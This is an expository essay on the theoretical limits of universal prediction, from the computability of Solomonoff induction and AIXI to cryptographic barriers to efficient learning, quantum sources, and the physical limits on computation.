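Logicians rank uncomputable questions in the arithmetical hierarchy by how many times "there is" and "for every" alternate in them. Asking whether a program halts means asking whether there is a step at which it stops. Asking whether a web server will always respond ranks higher, because it means asking whether, for every request, there is a step at which it answers. Limit-computable questions, the highest that an ordinary machine can approach by successive guesses, are exactly those that a machine with a halting oracle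 could settle.

Leike and Hutter placed several versions of Solomonoff's theory in the hierarchy, and did the same for AIXI, a theoretical agent that repeatedly takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. AIXI weights every semicomputable environment, as the universal predictor weights sources, and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) considers agents that plan over an unlimited future but give less weight to distant rewards.

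| Quantity or agent | Position |
|---|---|
| Universal prior of a string | Semicomputable, not computable |
| Universal predictor's probability for the next symbol | Limit computable, not semicomputable |
| Universal prior with stalling programs removed | Not limit computable* |
| AIXI as first defined, even if near-optimal actions are enough | Not limit computable* |
| AIXI with a revised definition of expected reward, near-optimal actions only | Limit computable, not computable* |
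| An agent that already knows its computable environment, near-optimal actions only | Computable |

*The negative result holds for at least one choice of universal machine.

The predictor's probabilities fail to add up to 1 because some programs stall. Removing these programs would require knowing which programs go on printing forever, and no machine can find that out, even by successive guesses. Solomonoff's remedy, normalisation, keeps the predictions limit computable.

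AIXI raises two further difficulties. First, it can be very hard to establish that two actions are equally good, even though either will do if they are. Leike and Hutter avoid this by accepting any action whose expected reward is within a small margin of the best. Second, the original definition of expected reward considers only futures in which the environment never stops, so using it requires knowing whether the environment will stop. A revised definition removes this requirement by building up the expected reward one step at a time.

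With both changes, the agent is limit computable. Leike and Hutter present this as their main result because they hold that an ideal agent would be useless as a guide to research if no machine could even approximate it. The last row of the table suggests that the remaining uncomputability comes from AIXI having to learn which environment it is in, since a machine can plan in a known, computable environment to within any margin of error.

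### What a computable predictor can learn

If no machine can learn every computable sequence, which collections of sequences can a machine learn? Mark Gold studied a version of this question in 1965 and 1967. In his setting, called identification in the limit, the learner sees a sequence one symbol at a time and names a program after each symbol. It succeeds if it eventually settles on a program that generates the whole sequence, though it need not detect that it has done so. Gold, like Putnam, found that no machine succeeds on all computable sequences.

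Belot's *Mechanical Turkeys* credits the Latvian computer scientist Jānis Bārzdiņš with an exact account of which collections of sequences a machine can learn to predict. The machine must always guess 0 or 1, and it learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes on it. A single such machine can learn every sequence in a collection exactly when some machine can generate a list of computable sequences that includes the whole collection.

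For one half of the proof, we start with the list and predict using the first sequence on it that agrees with the data so far. Every wrong sequence ahead of the right one eventually disagrees with the data, and once they all have, every prediction is correct. (If the list might run out of matching sequences, we can add every finite string followed by 0s.) For the other half, we start with a predictor and extend each finite string forever with the symbols the predictor outputs. The resulting list contains every sequence the predictor learns, because after the predictor's last mistake the sequence continues exactly as predicted.

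Lenore and Manuel Blum proved in 1975 that, in essence, a machine can list a collection in this way exactly when a single computable function bounds the time needed to compute each of its sequences. The function can grow as fast as we like, so sequences within the limit may still take too long to compute in practice. The primitive-recursive sequences meet this condition, which is why Leshem could find a computable predictor for them. The collection of all computable sequences does not meet it, because for any computable time limit, some computable sequences take longer.

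A predictor may learn more sequences if it is allowed to give no answer on some inputs. A sequence is self-describing if it begins with k 0s and then a 1, and program number k generates the whole sequence. A predictor can learn all such sequences by guessing 0 until the first 1 appears, counting the 0s before it, and running the program with that number. It makes only one mistake on any self-describing sequence, but if the data begin with the number of a program that stalls, it waits forever. A predictor that always answers cannot learn all self-describing sequences because, by a standard theorem, a program can obtain its own number, print that many 0s followed by a 1, and then print the opposite of each prediction.

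Another result in Belot's survey does not rely on a coding trick as the self-describing sequences do. In 1975 Kārlis Podnieks showed that a machine can predict every computable sequence with a proportion of errors that falls to zero, provided it may sometimes give no answer. After n symbols, Podnieks's machine runs all programs numbered up to log₂ n until one of them has reproduced the data and printed one more symbol, which the machine uses as its prediction. It makes at most log₂ n wrong predictions in the first n symbols, because a program that has predicted wrongly once will never match the data again. If program number N generates the sequence, the machine always answers once it has seen 2^N symbols.

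Putnam's diagonal argument does not apply to this machine, although it looks like the universal learner he ruled out. If the adversary waits for a prediction that never comes, it stops printing and so produces no infinite sequence. This must happen at some point, because otherwise the adversary would produce a computable sequence on which the machine is wrong every time. The missing predictions are a serious drawback for users, who cannot tell while waiting whether a prediction will come.

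The guarantee can also take effect extremely late. For program number 20, the machine fails on at most about 0.1% of the first billion symbols. But if we number programs in order of length, a ten-bit program has a number of around 1,000. The machine is then guaranteed to answer only after 2¹⁰⁰⁰ symbols, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Bayesian methods do not extend what computable learners can achieve, but Belot finds that a computable Bayesian can learn any collection of sequences that some computable predictor can learn. However, the more powerful of these Bayesians do not, in general, become highly confident in their predictions, even after they have stopped making mistakes. This is odd, because growing evidence is supposed to make a Bayesian more confident. The more powerful Bayesians also cannot, in general, build everything they know about the problem into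 their starting probabilities.

With a suitable oracle, a learner could identify every computable function in the limit, and the oracle need not be as strong as a halting oracle. In *Inductive inference and unsolvability* (1991), Adleman and Blum determined how hard this problem is and showed that many other problems have the same degree of unsolvability. The oracles that suffice are called "high". By a theorem of Donald Martin, these are the oracles that make it possible to compute a function that eventually overtakes every computable function. This is closely connected to the Blums' result, because such a function provides a time limit that every program generating an infinite sequence will eventually keep to, and a learner can use that limit to discard programs that stall.

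Belot's *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* compares how many sequences a predictor learns with how many it fails to learn. When a predictor learns a sequence, its guesses after its last mistake determine the rest, so a finite string is enough to specify the whole sequence. A predictor therefore learns only countably many sequences, but there are uncountably many infinite sequences if we include the uncomputable ones.

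Among computable sequences, a predictor's successes and failures are equally numerous, so Belot compares them with a game in which two players take turns adding finite strings to a growing sequence. The second player wants the predictor to fail. On each turn, she adds symbols that contradict the predictor's guesses until its success rate falls below a third. Whatever strings the first player adds, the rate keeps falling below a third, so the predictor does not learn the sequence. A computer could play her strategy against any predictor that always answers. In this sense, failures are far more common than successes for every predictor. However, the comparison gives simple patterns no more weight than contrived ones, so it does not measure how often a predictor would fail on the sequences people encounter.

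### Putnam's alternative

Putnam thought that the hypothetico-deductive method, which scientists use, satisfies both of his demands, and that Carnap had left out its essential part. In this method, people propose hypotheses over time, and at each stage scientists accept the earliest proposal that agrees with all the data so far. If anyone proposes the true hypothesis, scientists will eventually accept it and never give it up. The rule for choosing among proposals is simple enough for a machine to follow.

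A scientist's predictions therefore depend on the theories people have thought of as well as on the observations. Putnam considered the dependence on theories essential. He complained that on Carnap's approach, a machine given all the observations could make the best prediction without any theory, so science "could in principle be done by a moron (or an electronic computer)".

The philosophers Kevin Kelly, Cory Juhl and Clark Glymour replied in 1994 that the method detects every computable pattern only if somebody eventually proposes every computable hypothesis. No machine can list all of those hypotheses and nothing else, so the supply of proposals acts as an oracle. If Putnam's scientists may use an oracle, they argued, Carnap's methods should be allowed one too. Sterkenburg reports and develops this argument.

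Alternatively, we can count generating hypotheses as part of the method. If scientists generate them by some computable process, then science as a whole is a computable predictor, and an adversary can construct a computable pattern that it will never detect. Scientists would then have the same limit as machines. Putnam could avoid this conclusion only by holding that people invent theories in a way that no machine could reproduce, and Sterkenburg asks how we would know that.

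Putnam acknowledged that any method whose predictions depend only on past observations must either be uncomputable in practice or miss some law. Kelly, Juhl and Glymour suggested that he could make a more modest claim, that the hypothetico-deductive method is a general plan for building learners. For each computable pattern, some computable learner built to this plan will detect it, so a scientist loses nothing by adopting the plan. They were not convinced that this rescued his argument, because he would then be endorsing the plan while calling every learner built to it inadequate.

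Sterkenburg adds that Carnap can use the same defence. For each computable pattern there is also a computable Bayesian learner that will detect it, namely one that gives the pattern some initial weight. The hypotheses given weight then play the role that Putnam reserved for theories.

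## Why fast universal prediction would break cryptography

Putnam's diagonal argument no longer applies if we consider only sources that run quickly and allow the learner somewhat more time than the source takes. The adversary in that argument must run the predictor to choose each symbol, so it always takes longer than the predictor and is too slow to count as one of these sources. The problem also becomes computable, because a learner that knows how long the source may run can stop any program that takes longer. Most computer scientists still think, for reasons that come from cryptography, that no single fast learner could predict every fast source.

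### Prediction with a time limit

*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) surveys this field and defines a task called sequence extrapolation. An unknown program of at most s bits, which may toss coins, runs for at most t steps and prints m blocks of n bits each. We pick a position at random and show the learner all the blocks before it. The learner must then generate a block from nearly the same distribution as the true next block given the earlier blocks, so that no event differs in probability by more than ε. It may fail with probability at most δ over the choice of position and the program's coin tosses. The same learner must succeed on every such program, in time polynomial in s, t, n, m, 1/ε and 1/δ.

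A learner with no time limit can solve the task. There are fewer than 2^(s+1) programs of at most s bits, so the learner can run them all for t steps and weight them as the universal predictor does. By Solomonoff's argument, it then needs on the order of s/(ε²δ) blocks, regardless of n and t. For a program of 1,000 bits, with ε and δ both 0.1, that is about a million blocks. But the learner would take too long, because it would have to run more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs.

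### One-way functions and pseudorandom generators

A one-way function is easy to compute, but no efficient algorithm can invert it on typical outputs. Multiplying large primes is a well-known candidate. A computer can multiply two 1,000-digit primes in a fraction of a second, but nobody knows a fast way to recover them from the product. To define the term exactly, let f be an easily computed function and x a random n-bit input. An algorithm receives f(x) and succeeds if it finds any input with the same output. The function is one-way if every efficient algorithm, even a randomized one, has a chance of success that shrinks faster than 1/nᵏ for every positive integer k as n grows.

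Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A fast algorithm for the guest-list problem would invert every candidate, so a proof would also show that no such algorithm exists. The evidence for one-way functions is that some candidates have withstood decades of attack. Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, mention factoring, discrete logarithms and lattice problems, and note that a quantum computer could solve the first two. They call the existence of one-way functions the most important open problem in cryptography, because private-key encryption and digital signatures are possible if and only if such functions exist.

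A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses. If the seed has 1,000 bits and the output 2,000, the generator can produce at most one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of the strings of that length. Someone with unlimited time could therefore recognise its outputs by trying every seed. Johan Håstad, Russell Impagliazzo, Levin and Michael Luby proved that any one-way function can be used to build such a generator. The converse, that such a generator yields a one-way function, is simpler to prove, because a fast method for recovering seeds would also distinguish the outputs from coin tosses.

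Andrew Yao's 1982 argument turns a test that distinguishes a generator's outputs from random strings into a way to predict the generator's bits. Suppose the test accepts 60% of the generator's outputs and 50% of truly random strings, all 1,000 bits long. Now take strings whose first j bits come from the generator and the rest from coin tosses. As j rises from 0 to 1,000, the acceptance rate rises by ten percentage points, so each additional generator bit raises it by 0.01 percentage points on average. This lets us predict a bit from those before it. We guess the bit, add random bits after it, and run the test. If the test accepts, we keep the guess, and otherwise we reverse it. Goldberg and colleagues give a version that guarantees a success rate of at least 50.005% in this example, averaged over positions.

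Cryptographers count even this tiny advantage as a break, because it shrinks only in proportion to the length of the string. Conversely, any predictor that beats chance can be turned into a test by counting its correct predictions. A stream therefore passes every efficient test exactly when no efficient learner can predict its next bit noticeably better than a coin flip.

### A stream from a cipher

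The Advanced Encryption Standard is a published cipher that protects much of the traffic on the web. Its most common form takes a secret 128-bit key and a 128-bit block, and returns a scrambled block. Suppose a source generates a key by tossing a coin 128 times, then encrypts the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3, ... and prints the results in order. The program fits in a few kilobytes, and an ordinary processor prints millions of blocks a second.

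A learner with unlimited time that knows the design but not the key starts with 2¹²⁸ candidates, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Each bit of the stream rules out about half of the wrong keys. After 128 bits, about one wrong key should be left. After 148, the chance that any is left is about one in a million, and after 256 it is less than one in 10³⁸. Once only the true key is left, the learner predicts every bit correctly. If it starts with equal weight on every key, its total log loss cannot exceed 128 bits.

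A machine that tested 10¹⁸ keys a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all, and nobody has published a much faster method. An efficient learner is therefore believed to still be guessing after a million bits, with a total loss of about a million bits. If the learner were told the key, it would predict every later bit with zero loss.

Putnam's adversary defeats one predictor, but another predictor can easily learn its output. The cipher's designers did not target a particular learner, but if the cipher is as strong as it seems, every efficient learner fails to predict its stream for almost every key.

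The results that follow are about families of functions in which the key can have any length. A single cipher with a fixed key length is not enough for a theorem, because trying all 2¹²⁸ keys takes a fixed amount of time, and in complexity theory an algorithm is inefficient only if its running time grows too fast as the key gets longer.

### Learning a rule from examples

Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed in 1986 how to turn a pseudorandom generator into a pseudorandom function, a function with a secret key that no efficient observer can tell from a random function, even by choosing the inputs. They start with a generator that doubles the length of its seed. To compute the function, we feed the key into the generator and keep the left half of the output if the first bit of the input is 0, or the right half if it is 1. We feed that half back in and choose again using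 the next bit, and the half we keep after the last bit is the function's value. A function on n-bit inputs has 2ⁿ values, but computing any one of them takes only n uses of the generator. To prove that the function looks random, we replace the intermediate values with truly random ones, one level at a time. An efficient observer who could detect any of these replacements could also tell the generator's output from random bits.

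In a 1984 paper, the computer scientist Leslie Valiant defined "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. The learner receives inputs labelled by an unknown rule and must, with high probability, find a hypothesis that correctly labels nearly all further inputs from the same source. Valiant observed in the same paper that a fast learner for all efficiently computable rules would break pseudorandom functions. Suppose we label examples with a function that is either pseudorandom or truly random, train the learner on them, and check its prediction on a new input. The learner is right half the time if the function is truly random, because the examples contain no information about the new label, but more often if the function is pseudorandom, because an efficiently computable rule produces the labels. We can therefore use the learner's success rate to distinguish the two kinds of function.

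The class of all efficiently computable rules is very large, but at the end of the 1980s Michael Kearns and Valiant proved that much simpler rules are also hard to learn if problems such as factoring are hard. Their examples include short logical formulas and finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of states and no other memory. The proof uses public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a private key can read it. An eavesdropper can encrypt as many 0s and 1s as she likes, which gives her unlimited examples of ciphertexts labelled with the bits they encrypt. If the decryption rule can be written as a short formula, a learner for short formulas would let her read other people's messages.

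Kearns and Valiant's result holds whatever form the learner's hypothesis takes, even if the hypothesis only needs to predict slightly better than chance. But it concerns learners that must work for any distribution of inputs, including encrypted messages.

### Extrapolation and inversion

In 1990 Impagliazzo and Levin applied these ideas to Solomonoff's problem. They studied a task called universal extrapolation, which Liu and Pass describe in terms of a polynomial-time machine M that tosses coins and prints a string. Given the beginning of the string, the task is to sample a continuation with the right probabilities. Universal extrapolation is possible if some efficient algorithm can do this for every such M. Impagliazzo and Levin proved that it is possible exactly when one-way functions do not exist.

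For one direction, suppose there are no one-way functions. The function that maps M's coin tosses to the first i symbols M prints is easy to compute, so some efficient algorithm inverts it. By a result of Impagliazzo and Luby, we can even choose almost uniformly among all the sequences of coin tosses that would have produced the data. To predict the next symbols, we run M on the chosen sequence and read off what it prints after the first i symbols. In the cipher example, inverting the function means finding the key.

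For the other direction, suppose that universal extrapolation is possible. Given the beginning of a pseudorandom generator's output, the algorithm can then predict what follows better than chance, so no generator is secure. Since every one-way function yields a secure generator, there are no one-way functions.

This algorithm is given M, which a universal learner does not have. Applying the method to a universal machine that runs a random program for t steps would give a fast version of the universal prior. But a particular source with an s-bit program is chosen with probability only about 2⁻ˢ, so an inverter that works on nearly all outputs could still fail on everything this source prints.

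Shuichi Hirahara and Mikito Nanashima developed this approach in 2023. If one-way functions do not exist, a learner can sample from the fast universal prior without knowing the source, in time that grows exponentially with the data's computational depth. Depth is the difference between the data's description length under the fast universal prior (minus the logarithm of their probability) and their Kolmogorov complexity, which puts no limit on computing time. Data are deep if they have a description that is much shorter than the one under the fast prior but takes very long to unpack.

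A cipher's key illustrates the difference. Almost every key chosen by coin tosses has no description much shorter than itself, so the stream it produces is shallow. In general, the probability that a random program prints data of depth greater than d is at most about 2⁻ᵈ. But someone could choose as the key the first 1,000-bit number that passes a test that takes centuries to run. A fast program containing the 1,000-bit key would still produce the stream, but the stream's Kolmogorov complexity would be far lower than the program's length. If one-way functions don't exist, Hirahara and Nanashima's approach therefore gives an efficient learner for sources chosen by a fast random process, but it leaves open whether any efficient learner handles every fast source.

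If one-way functions exist, no efficient learner can predict every efficient source, even if it sees polynomially many observations and may err by a constant amount. Hiroka, Hsieh and Shirakawa (2026) state this classical result in *Universal Inductive Inference of Quantum States* and credit it to Moni Naor and Guy Rothblum (2006) as well as Hirahara and Nanashima.

### Measuring complexity quickly

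The universal predictor favours continuations that keep the Kolmogorov complexity of the data low, so a fast way to estimate complexity might give a fast predictor. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (Lu and Oliveira, 2022) defines the time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written Kᵗ(x), as the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps, where t depends on the length of x. It is computable, because we can try every program up to the length of x and stop each after t steps. Soviet mathematicians were already asking in the 1960s whether any method could avoid this kind of exhaustive search.

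Liu and Pass proved that one-way functions exist if and only if Kᵗ is mildly hard to compute on average, where t is any polynomial that exceeds the length of the string by at least some fixed percentage. "Mildly hard on average" means that there is some polynomial p such that every efficient algorithm gets Kᵗ wrong on at least a fraction 1/p(n) of the n-bit strings, for all sufficiently large n.

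The one-way function built from the hardness of Kᵗ takes a length ℓ and a string of bits, runs the first ℓ bits as a program for t steps, and returns ℓ together with whatever the program prints. If we could invert it, we could find Kᵗ(z) by looking for a program of length 1 that prints z, then of length 2, and so on until the inversion succeeds. An inverter may fail on some outputs, and because the function does not produce all strings equally often, those failures could be more common on random strings. But every string has a program only a few bits longer than itself, so the function produces each n-bit string at least roughly 1/n times as often as uniform random choice would. An inverter that fails rarely enough on the function's outputs therefore also rarely fails on random strings.

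For the converse, a pseudorandom generator's output has low Kᵗ, because the seed and the generator's code describe it, while a random string almost always has high Kᵗ. An algorithm that computed Kᵗ for every string could distinguish the two and break the generator. But an algorithm that is right on only most strings might make all its mistakes on the generator's outputs, which are a tiny minority of strings. Liu and Pass solve this by using a generator that adds only a few bits to its seed and keeps nearly all of the seed's randomness. Its outputs make up a large enough share of all strings that an algorithm that is right on most strings must be right on many of the outputs.

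Estimates of complexity are no easier to improve. Few strings have short programs, so a string's length is usually a good estimate of its complexity. For 1,000-bit strings, this estimate is more than 20 bits too high in only about one case in a million. Any efficient algorithm that achieved the same accuracy noticeably more often would break one-way functions.

An algorithm that estimated complexity well on every string would be even more powerful. Goldberg and colleagues present a theorem that Hirahara and Nanashima proved in 2026. If an efficient algorithm, given any string x of n bits and any t, returns a number between K(x) and Kᵗ(x) plus a small multiple of log n, then some efficient learner solves sequence extrapolation for every fast source, including those with maliciously chosen keys.

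The proof divides the past into a distant part and a recent part. Under this assumption, the output of an s-bit source almost always has a depth of at most about s. The depths of successive blocks, each measured given the earlier blocks, add up to little more than the depth of the whole output, so with enough blocks, most have very little depth given the earlier ones. The learner therefore gives the candidate programs the distant past as input and tests them only on the recent past, where sampling is fast.

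With single-bit blocks, and ε and δ both 0.1, a learner with unlimited time needs roughly 1,000 × s symbols, if we ignore constants and logarithms. The known guarantee for the fast learner requires roughly 10¹¹ × s. Whether a fast learner could succeed with as few symbols as the unlimited one is an open problem.

### Five learning tasks and five worlds

Goldberg and colleagues rank five learning tasks and show that a fast method for any of the first four gives a fast method for the next one down. The rules in the last three tasks are circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates whose size may grow polynomially.

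| Task | What an efficient learner must do |
|---|---|
| Extrapolation | Sample the next block of any fast source |
| Distribution learning | Study independent samples and build a program that generates more like them |
| Agnostic learning | Predict labels nearly as well as the best circuit, even if no circuit fits exactly |
| PAC learning with queries | Predict labels when some circuit fits exactly, and the learner may ask for the labels of inputs it chooses |
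| Heuristic learning | Do slightly better than chance, on average over rules and inputs that fast processes choose |

In the last three tasks, the inputs must also come from a fast process. Some steps down the table are simple. For example, independent samples written one after another form a sequence, so a method for extrapolation also learns distributions. The step from distributions to labels is harder, because a learned program may generate typical pairs of inputs and labels without being able to label a given input. To get the label, we have to find coin tosses that would make the program generate that input, which again requires inverting a function. Fast distribution learning would let us do this quickly, because it would rule out one-way functions.

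Even the weakest task is enough to break a pseudorandom function, by essentially Valiant's argument. One-way functions therefore rule out all five.

Nobody knows whether one-way functions exist, so in 1995 Impagliazzo described five possible worlds, which differ in how hard the problems in NP are. These are roughly the problems whose solutions are quick to check, like the guest list.

| World | What holds there | Efficient learning |
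|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | Fast algorithms solve every NP problem | All five tasks possible |
| Heuristica | Some instances are hard, but fast algorithms solve nearly all that arise | All five tasks possible |
| Pessiland | Typical instances can be hard, but there are no one-way functions | Heuristic learning possible, the full range unknown |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption does not | None of the five possible |
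| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption exists | None of the five possible |

Everyday use of public-key encryption assumes that we live in Cryptomania. The barrier to fast universal learning is only as certain as that assumption or the weaker one behind Minicrypt, and a proof that we live in Heuristica would remove the barrier. Computing the complexity measure Kᵗ exactly is an NP problem, but nobody knows whether a fast algorithm for it would lead to fast algorithms for all other NP problems, or whether fast estimates of Kᵗ would make typical NP problems easy. Goldberg and colleagues leave both questions open.

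The barrier also applies only to learners that must handle every efficient source or every small circuit. A learner that failed on ciphers but succeeded on everything else would be consistent with all these theorems. Goldberg and colleagues likewise argue that the success of practical machine learning does not threaten cryptography, since nobody has shown that its methods work for unrestricted circuits.

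Some restricted classes of rules have provably fast learners. A linear threshold rule adds up its inputs with fixed weights and outputs "yes" if the total is high enough, like a single unit in a simple neural network. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds weights that fit any set of examples labelled by such a rule, and polynomially many examples are enough for the result to generalise. In 2016 Marco Carmosino, Impagliazzo, Valentine Kabanets and Antonina Kolokolova found a learner for a richer class, circuits with a fixed number of layers that can also count modulo a prime number. It takes slightly more than polynomial time, chooses some of its own examples, and is designed to be right on most inputs when all are equally likely. It uses the unknown rule as part of a pseudorandom generator and learns the rule by breaking the generator.

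### Quantum sources

When a source produces a series of quantum systems, observing the earlier ones can change them, and they may remain entangled with later ones. Hiroka and colleagues asked whether Solomonoff's approach still works in this setting. In their model, an unknown program of at most s bits takes at most t steps to write out a circuit that prepares a long series of n-qubit systems. The learner receives the results of measurements on the earlier systems and a single copy of the state left after those measurements. It must produce a quantum state that reproduces the next measurement result, the next system after that measurement, and their correlations with the past.

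Estimating a quantum state normally requires many copies, so a single copy seems like too little. Earlier methods for sources that change over time estimate an average, which can hide simple patterns. For example, a source that prepares the bits 0101... and one that prepares 1010... both have the same average as a fair coin, although they differ at every position.

Hiroka and colleagues show that a learner with unlimited computation can succeed after O(s/(ε²δ)) rounds, where ε limits the distance between the predicted state and the true one, and δ is the allowed probability of failure, taken over a randomly chosen round and the earlier results. This number is of the same order as for classical sources, and does not depend on the number of qubits or the source's running time. No learner can do substantially better in the relevant range of ε and δ, even if the source is classical. A learner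 that must describe the next state, rather than produce one copy of it, is guaranteed to succeed after O(sn²/(ε⁴δ²)) rounds.

If one-way puzzles exist, fast universal prediction is impossible even for quantum computers. These puzzles are a quantum relative of one-way functions. An efficient quantum algorithm can generate a puzzle together with a valid answer, but no efficient quantum algorithm can find a valid answer from the puzzle alone. Assuming that one-way puzzles exist is less demanding than assuming that one-way functions do, because checking a puzzle's answer may be infeasible, whereas anyone can check a proposed inverse of a one-way function by computing the function.

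If one-way puzzles exist (security for infinitely many sizes is enough), no efficient quantum learner succeeds with polynomially many rounds, even on average over sources chosen by an efficient process. No one knows whether the converse holds for this task, but it does for a simpler one in which the learner sees and predicts only measurement results. With close to the ideal number of rounds, the simpler task is hard on average exactly when such puzzles exist, much as in Impagliazzo and Levin's theorem.

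### Predicting labels on unpredictable inputs

A learner may not need to predict all of its data. *Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) considers a learner that receives a series of inputs and only has to predict a yes-or-no label for each. The inputs come from an unknown process that runs in polynomial time, and they may depend on one another in any way. The labels come from a fixed rule in a known class, and the rule is chosen before the inputs appear.

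The class of rules must have a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. For rules of the form "yes if the number is at least θ", the VC dimension is 1, because no such rule labels a smaller number yes and a larger one no. The learner also needs a subroutine that finds a rule in the class that fits the given examples.

Under these assumptions, Voitovych and colleagues prove that a single algorithm works for every such process and every rule in the class. Its share of wrong predictions tends to zero as the number of rounds T grows, and it runs in polynomial time for a fixed VC dimension. The algorithm runs random programs to generate simulated input sequences, much as the universal prior does, and uses those sequences to choose among the rules that fit the labels so far. Most results in learning theory instead assume that inputs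 are independent or nearly so.

However, the wait can be extremely long. If the process has a program of s bits and the algorithm generates T² imaginary series, the main term in the bound on its mistakes is on the order of sT/log T. For s = 100 and T = 1,000,000, this is about five million mistakes in a million rounds, so the bound guarantees nothing. It becomes useful only when T is exponentially large in s.

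Some such delay is unavoidable if ciphers are secure. Suppose the binary digits of the threshold θ are a cipher's output stream, and each input is the midpoint of the interval in which θ must still lie. The next digit of θ determines whether θ is above or below the midpoint, so predicting the label means predicting the cipher's next digit. A short, fast program containing the key generates this process, which satisfies all the assumptions. The theorem still holds because, for any fixed key length, T eventually becomes large enough for the algorithm to find the key by brute force.

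Voitovych and colleagues obtain much better results if the learner has a conditional simulator, which can continue any given series of inputs with roughly the right probabilities. The learner then makes on the order of √(dT(1 + D)) mistakes, where T is the number of rounds, d is the VC dimension and D measures in bits how far the simulator is from the true process. With d = 1, D = 100 and a million rounds, this is about 10,000 mistakes, or 1% of rounds. But simulating every fast process in this way is universal extrapolation, which is impossible if one-way functions exist.

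Conditional simulation is feasible for some narrower families of processes. In a linear dynamical system, each state is a fixed linear function of the previous state plus random noise. Voitovych and colleagues construct one efficient simulator for all stable systems of this kind with bounded coefficients, so a learner can predict labels well in polynomial time without knowing which system produces the inputs.

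## What physics lets a learner compute

Physics limits how many steps a real learner can take and how much it can store. Even a learner that runs in polynomial time can need more energy than the Sun gives off. A Turing machine doesn't have these limits, because its time and tape are unlimited. But a real learner might also be able to compute things a Turing machine can't, if some physical process makes that possible.

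### Energy, speed and memory

Some computing steps must give off a minimum amount of heat. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer considered a computer that resets a bit to 0 whatever its previous value. The basic laws of motion never turn two different states into one, so a trace of the old value must survive somewhere. If the trace ends up in the random motion of molecules, the computer gives off at least k_BT ln 2 joules of heat, where T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

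That is a tiny amount, but it adds up over a long search. Suppose a learner tries every possible key to a cipher and erases one bit per trial. For a 128-bit key, the heat comes to about 10¹⁸ joules, roughly what the world's power stations generate in three or four days. For a 256-bit key, the learner would need all the energy in the mass of nearly two billion suns.

Landauer's bound applies only to steps that lose information. An AND gate loses information because an output of 0 could come from three different pairs of inputs, while a NOT gate loses none because its output determines its input. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can carry out any computation using only steps that lose no information, so in principle computing need not give off any heat.

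Energy also limits speed, and reversible steps do not remove that limit. Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) gives the limits for a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. The Margolus–Levitin theorem states that a quantum system with average energy E takes at least πħ/2E seconds to move to a perfectly distinguishable state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. It can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ such operations a second. If the kilogram's entire mass is counted as energy, using E = mc², the limit is about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Dividing the energy among many processors does not raise the total, because each then runs more slowly.

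Memory depends on how many states the matter can be in. Under the Bekenstein bound, a region of radius R containing energy E can hold at most 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits, where c is the speed of light. For a kilogram in a one-litre sphere, this is about 10⁴² bits. Lloyd's estimate is much lower because he calculated what the kilogram could store as hot radiation filling the litre. A black hole reaches the Bekenstein bound, but a one-kilogram black hole would be so small that it could hold far fewer than 10⁴² bits.

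| One-kilogram computer | Operations per second | Bits of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matter, with one bit per atomic nucleus | 10⁴⁰ | 10²⁵ |
| One litre of radiation | 5 × 10⁵⁰ | 2 × 10³¹ |
| Black hole | 5 × 10⁵⁰ | 4 × 10¹⁶ |

Lloyd does not claim anyone will ever reach these limits. The second computer's memory would be a plasma at more than half a billion degrees. The computer would also make errors, and erasing them gives off heat. To avoid overheating, it could make at most about one error in ten billion operations, and even then it would have to take in and give off about as much power as the Sun.

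### How far a search could get

Lloyd (2002), in *Computational capacity of the universe*, applied the same limits to all the matter from which light could have reached us since the Big Bang. This region has a radius of roughly ct, where t is the age of the universe. If its average density is ρ, it contains energy of about ρc² × (ct)³. Dividing by ħ gives the number of operations per second, and multiplying by t gives the total so far:

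number of operations ≈ ρc⁵t⁴/ħ ≈ 10¹²⁰.

The same matter could store about 10⁹⁰ bits. Lloyd raises the estimate to 10¹²⁰ if the gravitational field can store information too, but treats that figure as provisional because there is no complete quantum theory of gravity. For comparison, he estimated that all the computers ever built had performed at most about 2 × 10³¹ operations.

Lloyd's estimate of 10¹²⁰ operations for a computer made of all the matter in the observable universe, running since the Big Bang, is about 2³⁹⁹. There are just under 2³⁹⁸ programs of up to 397 bits, so if this computer tried every program, shortest first, at one operation per test, it would not yet have reached programs of 400 bits, the length of fifty characters of plain text. If each test took a million operations, the search would have stopped about 20 bits earlier. An error of a factor of a thousand in Lloyd's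 estimate would change this limit by only about 10 bits.

Waiting longer would hardly help. *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004) calculates that if the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating, any computer can perform only finitely many more operations, because distant matter becomes permanently unreachable. That total is comparable to Lloyd's figure for the past, and doubling the number of operations lets a search cover candidates only one bit longer. A quantum computer could search further, because Lov Grover's 1996 algorithm searches N candidates in about √N steps. This would raise the limit to at most about 800 bits, and no quantum algorithm can do better if testing candidates is the only source of information.

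These limits don't apply to a learner that has a better method than trying every program. The shortest program for a sequence that repeats a random-looking image of a million bits is about a million bits long, which is far too long to find by trying every program. But a learner can find the pattern by comparing the data with a copy shifted by one place, then two, and so on. This takes at most about a trillion comparisons, which an ordinary computer can do in under an hour.

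The 400-bit limit therefore matters only for problems that have no shortcut, and physics can't be used to determine which problems those are. For example, physical limits rule out trying every key of a cipher with a 1,000-bit key, even with Grover's algorithm, but whether a faster attack exists is a mathematical question.

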